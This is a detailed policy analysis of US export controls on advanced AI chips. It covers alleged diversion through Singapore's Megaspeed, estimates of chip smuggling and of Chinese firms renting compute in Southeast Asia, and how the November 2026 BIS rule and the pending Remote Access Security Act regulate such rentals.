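The main reason to suspect diversion is a gap between what Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia found at its sites. According to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs up to November 2025. When Nvidia counted the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for. Most were probably newer Blackwell chips, so they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

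But some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that the count did not cover, rather than in China. Epoch AI reasonably assumes that anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips were diverted.

American officials have confirmed that they are investigating but have not confirmed any diversion. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) gave this timeline:

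- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export control violations by Megaspeed.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

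The two departments issued the statement partly to correct what they called inaccurate information in the press. Eight days earlier, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described a New York Times report that the investigation stalled after the lawyer intervened. The statement does not mention the lawyer, so it leaves open whether the lawyer played a role.

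Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reported that BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

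BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. It can cite such a risk without showing that any chip has reached China. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported by late November.

Reuters then reviewed Megaspeed's records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The records include $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The contract total is almost three times Megaspeed's reported imports, so it does not show the value of the chips delivered.

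Two of the largest entries involve Apex. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centers outside China. These deals look more like renting computing power, which US rules largely allowed at the time, than smuggling. The records do not show any hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power.

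Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has opened an internal investigation, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says the subsidiary never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

There is much stronger public evidence that Megaspeed arranged to supply computing power to a Chinese company than that it sent chips to China. If investigators account for the 50,000 missing GPUs, the total in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion will fall by almost 40 per cent.

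### Nvidia's "no evidence" statement

When Jensen Huang said in the first half of 2025 that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, Singapore had already charged the three men, though with fraud rather than diversion. According to the later US indictment, servers worth at least $510 million were shipped to China that spring. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June.

Huang may not have known about the servers in the American case. Many customers get Nvidia's chips in servers built by other manufacturers, and prosecutors say the defendants deceived the compliance staff of the manufacturer in this case. Patel reports that Nvidia has repeatedly said it cannot see where hardware goes after it leaves authorized channels. If so, Nvidia's lack of evidence of diversion was never a good reason to think that diversion was rare.

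Since Sun's guilty plea, the statement can no longer be defended as a general claim. Nvidia now emphasizes its compliance policies. It says it is cooperating with congressional investigations and has given Washington the documents that officials requested on Megaspeed.

### How large is the problem?

Calculating a diversion rate for Southeast Asia requires the number of chips smuggled out through the region and the number delivered to it. The published estimates of smuggling cover all routes into China, and Nvidia's billing figures don't show how many chips were delivered to the region.

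The following table illustrates how much this matters. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, with a range of 110,000 to 751,000, and assumes that half of them passed through Southeast Asia. That share and the figures for regional deliveries are invented.

| Chips delivered to the region in 2025 | Diverted, low estimate | Diverted, median | Diverted, high estimate |
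|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 11% | 28% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 14% | 38% |
| 2,000,000 | 3% | 7% | 19% |

A diversion rate of 3 per cent would suggest that a few bad buyers had got past the checks, while 75 per cent would mean that most of the chips the region imported were bought to be sent elsewhere. The higher rate is hard to believe given how many large data centers operate there, but the published figures alone don't rule it out.

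The individual companies give a slightly better idea of how much diversion is possible. Prosecutors allege that at least a fifth of Company-1's servers went to China within about three weeks, and that most did eventually. At Megaspeed the share could be anything up to 37 per cent. Investigators looked into these companies because something seemed wrong, so an ordinary data center operator in Johor probably diverts far less. But one of the two was reportedly the region's largest importer, and the other, if Bloomberg is right, was central to a national AI programme, so officials can't assume that a buyer is safe because it is big or has government connections.

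The quantities that courts have established are much smaller than the estimates. According to Epoch AI, a plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global supports a figure of 1,776 H100s reaching China. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and puts the alleged total in the billions of dollars, most of which still has to be proved.

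By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips amount to roughly a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3 per cent of the world's, so even a large smuggling trade barely shows in Nvidia's sales. ChinaTalk notes, however, that Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so Chinese labs may struggle to keep large clusters of them running.

None of the estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may have fallen after investigators disrupted several large operations, but it isn't sure. BIS should soon be able to make better estimates, at least for the five countries on its November list. It could calculate a diversion rate for each country by comparing the licence applications and monthly shipment reports with inspections of the chips actually installed.

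## Renting: how much compute Chinese firms use abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips in places such as Johor, Malaysia, and use them without having to smuggle them into China. Renting probably gives these companies at least as much compute as smuggling does, and until November 2026 most lawyers and analysts considered it legal. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese customers rent, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than ten.

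### How a rental works

A data center in Southeast Asia with a Chinese tenant typically involves three parties:

| Party | What it supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Land, power and cooling | Private equity firms, regional conglomerates, operators with Chinese ties such as Bridge and DayOne |
| Chip owner | Servers and the network between them | Oracle, Aolani Cloud |
| Tenant | Code, training data and rent | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent |

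According to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 16 per cent of data centers in Southeast Asia are self-built, meaning that one company owns both the building and the chips, compared with 48 per cent in the United States. The rest of Southeast Asia's data centers are colocation sites, where the owner leases space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers.

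Small customers can rent a few chips by the hour, while large ones reserve whole clusters for years. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's compute in contracts of five to seven years. Nvidia's H100 went from flagship to two generations behind in about four years, so a contract that long covers nearly all the time the chips are competitive and is economically close to buying them.

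### Why firms train abroad and serve users at home

Sending training data abroad is fairly easy. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly four bytes each, they take up 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about 13 hours. Video takes up far more space, so a company training on it may prefer to fly hard drives to the data center.

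Chinese companies train models abroad mainly because the best chips are there. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to keep pace with one another, so slow chips or weak links between them hold up the whole run. Corvino notes in ChinaTalk that Chinese training clusters need the country's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. Answering a user's question takes only a few chips at a time, so a company can spread users' questions across many weaker chips, including the H20s and Huawei chips it already has in China.

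Chinese law also gives firms a reason to serve Chinese users from data centres in China. A reader of ChinaTalk suggested that restrictions on exporting Chinese user data are probably a bigger barrier to training abroad than network delay. A lab can send public web pages to Johor more freely than its users' private conversations, whether it wants to answer those conversations or train on them.

The division is not strict, because Chinese companies also have customers in Southeast Asia. A data center expert quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* says Chinese internet companies built there both to meet strong local demand and to get around the American ban. A company can truthfully say that a site serves local shoppers and still use the same servers to train a model at night.

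### Why renting was widely regarded as legal

Before November 2026, the licence requirement depended on who received the chip. A customer in Shenzhen who rented H100s from a Malaysian company did not receive a controlled item, and BIS had long advised that supplying computing power was not subject to its regulations.

ByteDance's subsidiary in Johor would have needed a licence to buy an H100, because its parent is Chinese, but it could rent the same chip from a Malaysian company. Even being on the Entity List did not clearly prevent a company from renting. The voice recognition company iFlytek, which Washington added to the list in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100s by early 2023, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*.

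Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. A sale of chips to a company operating there is not an export, so BIS had few ways to control what the company did with them. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily at home.

Washington knew about the gap. After the October 2022 controls, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, advised against restricting Chinese access to cloud computing at that stage because it thought a restriction was infeasible and might backfire. Tan argues that BIS could have used its chip export licences to set conditions on remote access. That would not have worked for a Malaysian-owned data center, though, because BIS did not yet require a licence for its chips.

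### The estimates

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) and Zakaria's ChinaTalk supply count both estimate the amount of rented compute directly. Garcia Herrero reports the Institute for Progress figures only as a share of China's total.

| Estimate | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's total | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zakaria, April 2026 | 1,026,000 (range 600,000–1.8 million) | 36% | Simulation based on known and suspected clusters |
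| King, May 2026, lower bound | 670,000 | Not given | Rentals reported in the press |
| King, May 2026, upper bound | About 9 million | Not given | All compute for rent worldwide |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | Not given | 23% | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, for 2027 | Not given | Possibly 32% | Not given |

King calculates the upper bound by subtraction. American chip designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Frontier labs use about 5 million of these, and further exclusions reduce the total to 9 million. Chinese firms could rent all 9 million only if they were the world's only other cloud customers, so the figure is a ceiling, not a serious estimate. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound, if the press reports are accurate.

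Zakaria also starts from reported clusters, but gives each a range of possible sizes and then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. This may explain much of the difference between a million and King's 670,000. The two estimates only weakly confirm each other, because both rely on press reports about the same companies.

### Why the estimates differ

Some published figures count the chips China owns, and others count the chips it uses. Epoch AI excludes compute rented abroad from its Chinese ownership totals, since those chips belong to companies such as Oracle. Counting rented chips can change the comparison with the United States considerably. American cloud companies hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, almost nine times the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside China. If Chinese customers rent a million of the American chips, the ratio of chips in use falls to just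 over five to one.

The rented share also depends on how much other compute is in China's total. If Chinese companies imported 900,000 H200s, about as many as CNAS thought the January rule would allow, Zakaria's rented share would fall from 36 per cent to 27 per cent with no change in the amount they rented. The Institute for Progress gives a lower share for 2026 than Zakaria's count implies, but this need not mean that it expects Chinese firms to rent less, since a forecast that assumes larger legal imports will show a smaller rented share.

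H100-equivalents also understate how useful the H20s in China are for running finished models. Rented chips therefore make up a larger share of China's capacity to train models than of its capacity to run them.

Corvino's demand-side estimate gives some idea of how much compute Chinese labs need for training:

- Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If such chips are in use 55 per cent of the time, the services need about 431,000.
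- Training needs another 128,000, which brings the total to about 558,000.
- Only about a fifth of all Chinese chips are working at any moment, so Corvino divides by 0.2 and arrives at 2.8 million.

If Corvino and Zakaria are roughly right, Chinese labs could do all their training on an eighth of the chips they rent abroad. But Corvino extrapolates from DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, and labs have probably done larger training runs since.

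Corvino's last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Dividing only the roughly 270,000 chips at work would give a total of about 1.4 million. The agreement between the two ChinaTalk totals therefore supports Zakaria's figure less than it first appears to. An estimate based on workloads also cannot show whether the chips are in Guizhou or Johor.

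Most of the uncertainty comes from unknown tenants. Garcia Herrero can link 32 per cent of data center capacity in four Southeast Asian countries to China, but the figure would be 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Even less is public about "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Zakaria has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for access but does not know how many neoclouds agreed.

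Governments could remove much of this uncertainty by making cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended this for AI compute, and the Biden administration proposed a regulation in January 2024. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such checks.

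### ByteDance and other large tenants

A few very large clusters probably account for much of the total. The smaller rentals that journalists have documented add up to very little:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train systems for finance and science. At roughly 2.5 H100s per chip, that is 5,800 H100-equivalents.
- Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or 37,500 H100-equivalents.

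It would take 27 deals the size of Tencent's to reach Zakaria's million. Tan, who describes both the Tencent and INF Tech cases, considers INF Tech's cluster far too small to train a frontier model. Running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, the cluster would need about six months to repeat Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1. That makes it small by 2026 standards but large enough to build a useful model.

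ByteDance is the most important tenant, mainly because of its cluster with Oracle in Johor. If the cluster had 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, it would provide about 625,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as King's lower bound and more than half of Zakaria's median. An error about this one site could change the estimated national total more than discovering dozens of smaller ones would.

ByteDance has other suppliers besides Oracle. Zakaria cites a Wall Street Journal report on its work with Nvidia through Aolani Cloud. Yicai Global reports that Thailand this year approved a $24.8 billion TikTok project to add servers in the country. According to Garcia Herrero, 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of a ByteDance loan that is reportedly meant for data centers in Southeast Asia. Neither sum can be converted into a number of chips, because the money may also pay for buildings, power and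 ordinary servers.

ByteDance and Alibaba both seem to train their most advanced language models in the region. TechSpot describes leasing from foreign-owned data centers as a central way for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia hardware within the rules of the time. Unlike the smuggling cases, these rentals were mostly open commercial deals with well-known companies. ByteDance, for example, could sign a contract with Oracle, so it had little need for front companies.

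### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

The most serious public accusation about rented chips concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, a week after the model's release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". He said the "likely" purpose was training and that Moonshot had broken US export rules (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

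Acquiring a server and accessing one are legally different. BIS confirmed in May that a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence to obtain GB300s anywhere in the world. But if Moonshot only rented time on servers that a Thai company had bought for itself, most lawyers would have considered this legal in July 2026. Whether Moonshot broke the rules in Thailand therefore depends largely on who owned the servers there and how the owner got them. The US government accuses Moonshot of both buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

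Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train Kimi K3. Researchers disagreed about whether there was enough time between the two models' releases to do this.

On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called them a form of "AI hegemony". The spokesperson added that many American companies distill Chinese models too, and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed China's interests. As reported in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), the statement deals with distillation and sanctions but does not mention Moonshot's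 alleged use of the chips in Thailand.

In a later report, from November, Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. With the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, or about 640 H100-equivalents, which is enough for experiments but far too little to train a model like Kimi K3. If the documents are genuine, these chips belong under smuggling in Zakaria's table, even though Moonshot rented them, because the United States does not allow their sale to China.

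Public evidence makes it plausible that Moonshot used restricted chips abroad, but does not establish that it trained Kimi K3 on them in Thailand.

### Is renting less dangerous than owning?

The main safeguard in renting out chips is that the owner can cut off access. If Chinese companies smuggled in 10,000 H100s and used them for five years, they would get 50,000 chip-years of computing. If they rented the same number and lost access after one year, they would get a fifth as much.

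How much this helps depends on what the tenant was doing:

| Use of the rented chips | What a cut-off stops | What the tenant keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The rest of the training run | Every version saved so far |
| Research experiments | Further experiments | The results |
| Serving users | The service, until it moves to other chips | The model |
| Hacking with many copies of a model | The copies on those chips | Whatever they have stolen |

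A cut-off is most likely to come too late when the tenant is training a model. Developers regularly save the state of a run in case of a crash. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, the saved state takes up about 6 terabytes, which a tenant can send home in an hour and twenty minutes. A landlord who ends the lease in the last week of a ten-week run therefore denies the tenant only that week's progress, and the tenant can finish the run on other chips if it has enough of them. For Kimi K3, a cut-off after July would have achieved nothing, because Moonshot had already published the model.

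A cut-off works much better against a service or a hacking campaign, which needs chips for as long as it runs. But Chinese companies serve most of their Chinese users from chips at home, so the owner of rented chips abroad has the most power over the work that these companies least need to send there.

Renting could also let Washington watch what Chinese labs do. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* notes that cloud companies can measure and limit each customer's compute with their ordinary billing systems. A bill for 50,000 chips running nonstop for two months would strongly suggest a large training run. ChinaTalk has similarly argued that cloud access allows finer distinctions between users than a ban on chip sales does. A cloud company can serve a Chinese hospital and refuse a weapons laboratory, whereas it is hard to find out who uses a chip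 once it is in China.

This advantage is smaller in practice. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they technically could. American law lets intelligence agencies collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers, but getting it from a Malaysian provider is harder. Tenants can also use shell companies to hide who they are, or split their work among several data centers. Splitting the work is easy for experiments and for serving users, but much harder for one large training run.

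Military users have more reason than commercial firms to want their own chips. Autonomous weapons and battlefield systems can't rely on a link to a data center in Johor, and an army is unlikely to send its secrets to a data center operator that has to obey US orders. But it could use a model that a commercial lab had trained there and brought back to China.

Tan also sets out an argument for letting Chinese firms keep renting compute for now. The United States could cut off access quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but it can use this threat only once, and using it too early would push Beijing to make more of its own chips. The weakness is that Chinese labs keep every model they train in the meantime, so if they rent chips mainly for training, the threat loses value with each model they finish.

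A rented chip is less dangerous than an owned one, though only slightly so for training. Access to more or better chips can easily outweigh that difference. King notes that Washington reportedly capped H200 licences at 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, while Chinese companies could rent any number of the more powerful Blackwells. Tom's Hardware reports that after Nvidia introduced its newer Rubin generation in January 2026, Chinese developers began negotiating to rent it in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Before BIS began requiring licences for large rentals in November, a Chinese lab could rent chips two generations ahead of the best ones it could legally buy.

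## How the November 2026 rule restricts renting

The November 2026 rule closed much of this route by adding section 744.24 to BIS's regulations. The section requires anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data center to get a licence if they know the data center will provide Chinese companies with a significant amount of compute. It does not require a licence for the rental itself.

### Who needs a licence

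The requirement applies to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, which could be an American distributor, a server maker in Taiwan or the data center operator. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory on its own.

The control applies in every country. Suppliers need a licence for chips that Tencent will rent in Japan, for example, even though Japan is not one of the five listed countries. The control also covers chips for American operators, because BIS exempted them only from the five-country requirement. If Oracle wants more chips in Johor for ByteDance's language models, its suppliers need a licence.

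A supplier needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese customers at the time of the transaction. Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a server maker that has read about an operator's large Chinese tenant can't claim ignorance. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A supplier that asks the right questions but is convincingly lied to probably doesn't have knowledge in this sense.

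Read literally, the condition applies to the whole data center. If Chinese tenants used 1,000 of the 20,000 H100s at a site in Germany, suppliers would need a licence for every further chip they sent there, including chips for a German hospital. An operator with a few Chinese customers therefore has a strong reason to move them to a separate site or drop them.

### Which customers count

The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It covers TikTok's Singaporean subsidiary because its parent, ByteDance, is based in China, but it doesn't cover an American company's Shanghai office. It also doesn't cover a start-up that Chinese engineers run from Singapore, unless the start-up's ultimate parent is in China. Some Chinese founders may therefore move their headquarters abroad, though that is a big step to take just to rent chips.

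The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect access" and compute supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. If an operator in Johor rents chips to a broker in Singapore, which then rents them to a company in Shenzhen, the operator is giving the Shenzhen company indirect access. The word "for" seems to cover a Thai company that trains a model on a Chinese lab's behalf, even if the lab never logs in.

### The threshold

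BIS counts a volume of compute as significant when its aggregate TPP exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can have up to 757 of them without exceeding the threshold. For the GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 systems, the limit is 200. The last column of the table shows how long the permitted number of chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would take to repeat Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1.

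| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold | Time to repeat the Llama 3.1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,403 | 4 years |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 757 | 4 years |
| GB300 GPU (2025) | 60,000 | 200 | 6 years |

The GB300s take longer because their high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is of little use for training.

The large rentals that journalists have documented are far above the threshold. The Financial Times reported that Tencent had contracted to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. At 60,000 TPP each, they total 360 million TPP, or 30 times the threshold, and could repeat the Llama 3.1 run in about 11 weeks. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total more than 40 times the threshold. Even INF Tech's much smaller cluster of 2,300 Blackwell chips totals seven or eight times the threshold.

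BIS could therefore have set the threshold at 240 million TPP, 20 times as high, and still required licences for both of Tencent's deals. The lower figure also brings in many customers that are not training anything near the frontier:

- A Chinese company might rent 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot for customers in Indonesia. That is about 0.2 per cent of what Corvino estimates Chinese AI services need.
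- A carmaker might train driver-assistance software on recorded video.
- A drug company might simulate how molecules bind to proteins.

BIS says it wants to control computing power at a level useful for "training or running" advanced models, so it meant to include services such as the chatbot. But BIS emphasizes training in its summary of the rule, and 758 H100s are a tiny cluster for training such models.

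A lab could still do useful work with 757 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. The lab could match that in about five months, though the resulting model would be impressive only by the standards of December 2024. It could also use the cluster to test ideas for a larger run.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s for five hours exceeds the threshold, although it gets only 25,000 hours of chip time. One that rents 700 H100s for three years stays below it, although it gets more than 18 million hours. A limit on total operations would better distinguish large training runs from short experiments, but a supplier would have to predict the customer's use before shipping the chips.

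BIS's introduction to the rule also leaves unclear whether operators must add together the compute their Chinese customers rent. It refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 700 H100s at one site, none exceeds the threshold alone, but together they exceed it nine times over. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of companies in the plural, and a cautious operator will count the customers' combined compute.

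### Linked data centers

An operator could try to stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several buildings. BIS therefore adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If a Chinese customer uses 700 H100s at each of an operator's five linked sites, the total is 3,500, so suppliers need a licence. Each site would stay below the threshold if the five were separate.

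The definition also creates a problem for ordinary cloud companies, which link their sites so that one can take over when another fails. If a company has sites in Frankfurt, Tokyo and Johor, its Chinese customers at all three might count together. Morrison Foerster advises such operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and to comment on the threshold and how BIS aggregates sites.

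A Chinese company can still rent 200 GB300s from each of 30 unrelated operators, because BIS limits what each data center supplies, not what each customer obtains. Tencent could in principle replace all 6,000 chips in Indonesia this way without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. But it would be very hard to split a large training run across 30 sites that are not supposed to share workloads.

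The best argument for a low threshold is that it makes splitting a large rental across sites harder. With a threshold of 240 million TPP, Tencent would need only two unlinked sites with 3,000 chips each, and either could train a fairly large model. With a threshold of 12 million, it would need 30 sites, each with a separate contract that might make a supplier suspicious. The drawback is that BIS would also require licences for many harmless customers.

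### Later changes of use

The licence requirement can also arise long after a chip has reached the data center, because a new use can count as an in-country transfer even if the chip stays in its rack. The owner or operator must then obtain the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original export.

If an Indonesian company buys 6,000 GB300s for local banks and the banks cancel, the company needs a licence before it lets Tencent use more than 200 of the chips. The supplier that shipped them did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect the change of customer.

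Under section 744.24, a company that knows of the prohibited use also can't rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with little American content. American chips built into an expensive Japanese supercomputer therefore remain controlled, however small their share of the machine's value.

### Recommender systems and licence review

Chips used for commercial recommender systems need no licence under section 744.24. A Norwegian operator could therefore let TikTok use 10,000 H100s to choose which videos people see next. If TikTok's parent company moved 1,000 of those chips to training a language model, the operator would need a licence for those 1,000.

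The operator may not notice if ByteDance uses chips rented for recommender systems to do other work, because both can run on the same servers and cloud companies generally do not monitor what their customers run. A contract that limits ByteDance to recommender systems would give the operator some legal protection, but only technical checks or the customer's honesty would ensure that the chips are used only for that purpose. The exception makes sense as a way to avoid disrupting online shops, but it also gives tenants an obvious false explanation for why they need a large cluster.

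Anyone who does need a licence gets case-by-case review, which is more lenient than the treatment of Chinese companies that want to own the chips. BIS would by default refuse an application from ByteDance's subsidiary in Johor to buy H200s, but it has no default answer if a Malaysian company applies to buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary. BIS can defend the difference on the grounds that the owner can cut off a renter's access, although this is a weak safeguard when the renter is training a model.

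BIS might ask companies that rent out chips for the same certificates as under its January 2026 policy on sales to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, those certificates cover remote users as well as direct recipients. BIS could also limit which AI models their customers may train.

### Ninety days for existing services

Data centers that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An application that BIS is still reviewing on that date may not be enough. The comment period ends on 19 January, only four weeks before the deadline, so an operator that hopes BIS will raise the threshold can't safely wait for that decision before applying.

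BIS says that operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual way to enforce a licence requirement, probably explained by the rule's legal design. If the chips are already in place and the customer has not changed, there is no new export, reexport or transfer to license, but BIS can still refuse to let the operator have more chips. That threat may deter a company that expects to replace its servers every few years as much as a fine would, but it matters less to an operator that plans to run its existing H100s until they wear out.

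### A control on the chip, not the service

BIS's 2009 advisory opinion is still an obstacle to regulating the rental itself. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the November rule narrows the agency's old position considerably without overturning it. BIS could restrict renting without first declaring that computing power is an export, because it tied the licence to the chip's movement and to later changes in its use.

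This design leaves out data centers in the United States, because a sale within the country is not an export. Rogelberg reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Fortune, 2026) that both the Biden and Trump administrations have let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States.

The gap could be large, because the United States has far more compute than Southeast Asia. A Chinese lab that loses access to chips in Johor might try to rent replacements in Virginia, and an American cloud company might refuse for fear of Congress. But if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, it makes little sense to require a licence for chips in Germany and not for the same chips in Virginia.

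The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026).

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers negligent as well as deliberate access.

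| | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS can license | The chip's export, reexport or transfer | The remote access itself |
| Chips in US data centers | Not covered | BIS could cover them |
| Chips installed before November 2026 | Covered mainly through the threat of future restrictions | BIS could cover them directly |
| Customers | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Any foreign person BIS chooses to cover |
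| Technology | Advanced AI chips and related items | Any item under US export jurisdiction |
| Status | In force since 19 November 2026 | Passed by the House, pending in the Senate |

The bill would restrict nothing until BIS wrote regulations setting the items, customers and thresholds. BIS could make those regulations much wider or narrower than section 744.24. The 2024 version of the bill mentioned remote access to quantum computers. The Senate's version refers to training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights.

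Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced that version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), on 17 December 2025. It went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, and Latham & Watkins reported in March that it was awaiting action there. The firm saw "a fair chance" that the bill would eventually become law. The bill-tracking site Congress Docket, in *Remote Access Security Act*, dates the last action on the House bill to 13 January 2026.

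Cloud companies would have to learn more about their customers under either approach. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a note for the law firm Crowell, Wise (2026) tells them to expect to have to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions. The news agency IANS describes a lighter proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. These reports might help BIS find customers who hide their identity, but a provider that profits from a suspicious customer has little reason to report them.

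### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also makes assertions in the November rule about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule existed. Morrison Foerster considers these assertions contestable. The dispute matters because an operator could face penalties for past transactions even if it now stops serving Chinese customers.

In their defense, operators can cite the advisory opinions and statements from Congress. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate bill, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" when bad actors trained models on chips they accessed remotely. It would be hard to call an operator reckless for believing the same thing in 2025.

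The opinions are narrower than this defence implies. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS issued them for particular sets of facts and never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. In 2009 BIS said that when a customer creates data or technology on a provider's computers and then exports it, the provider is not the exporter. The 2014 opinion concerned customers who use software online without downloading it. Neither opinion settles whether a company may ship thousands of chips to Malaysia when it knows that a Chinese company ordered the whole cluster.

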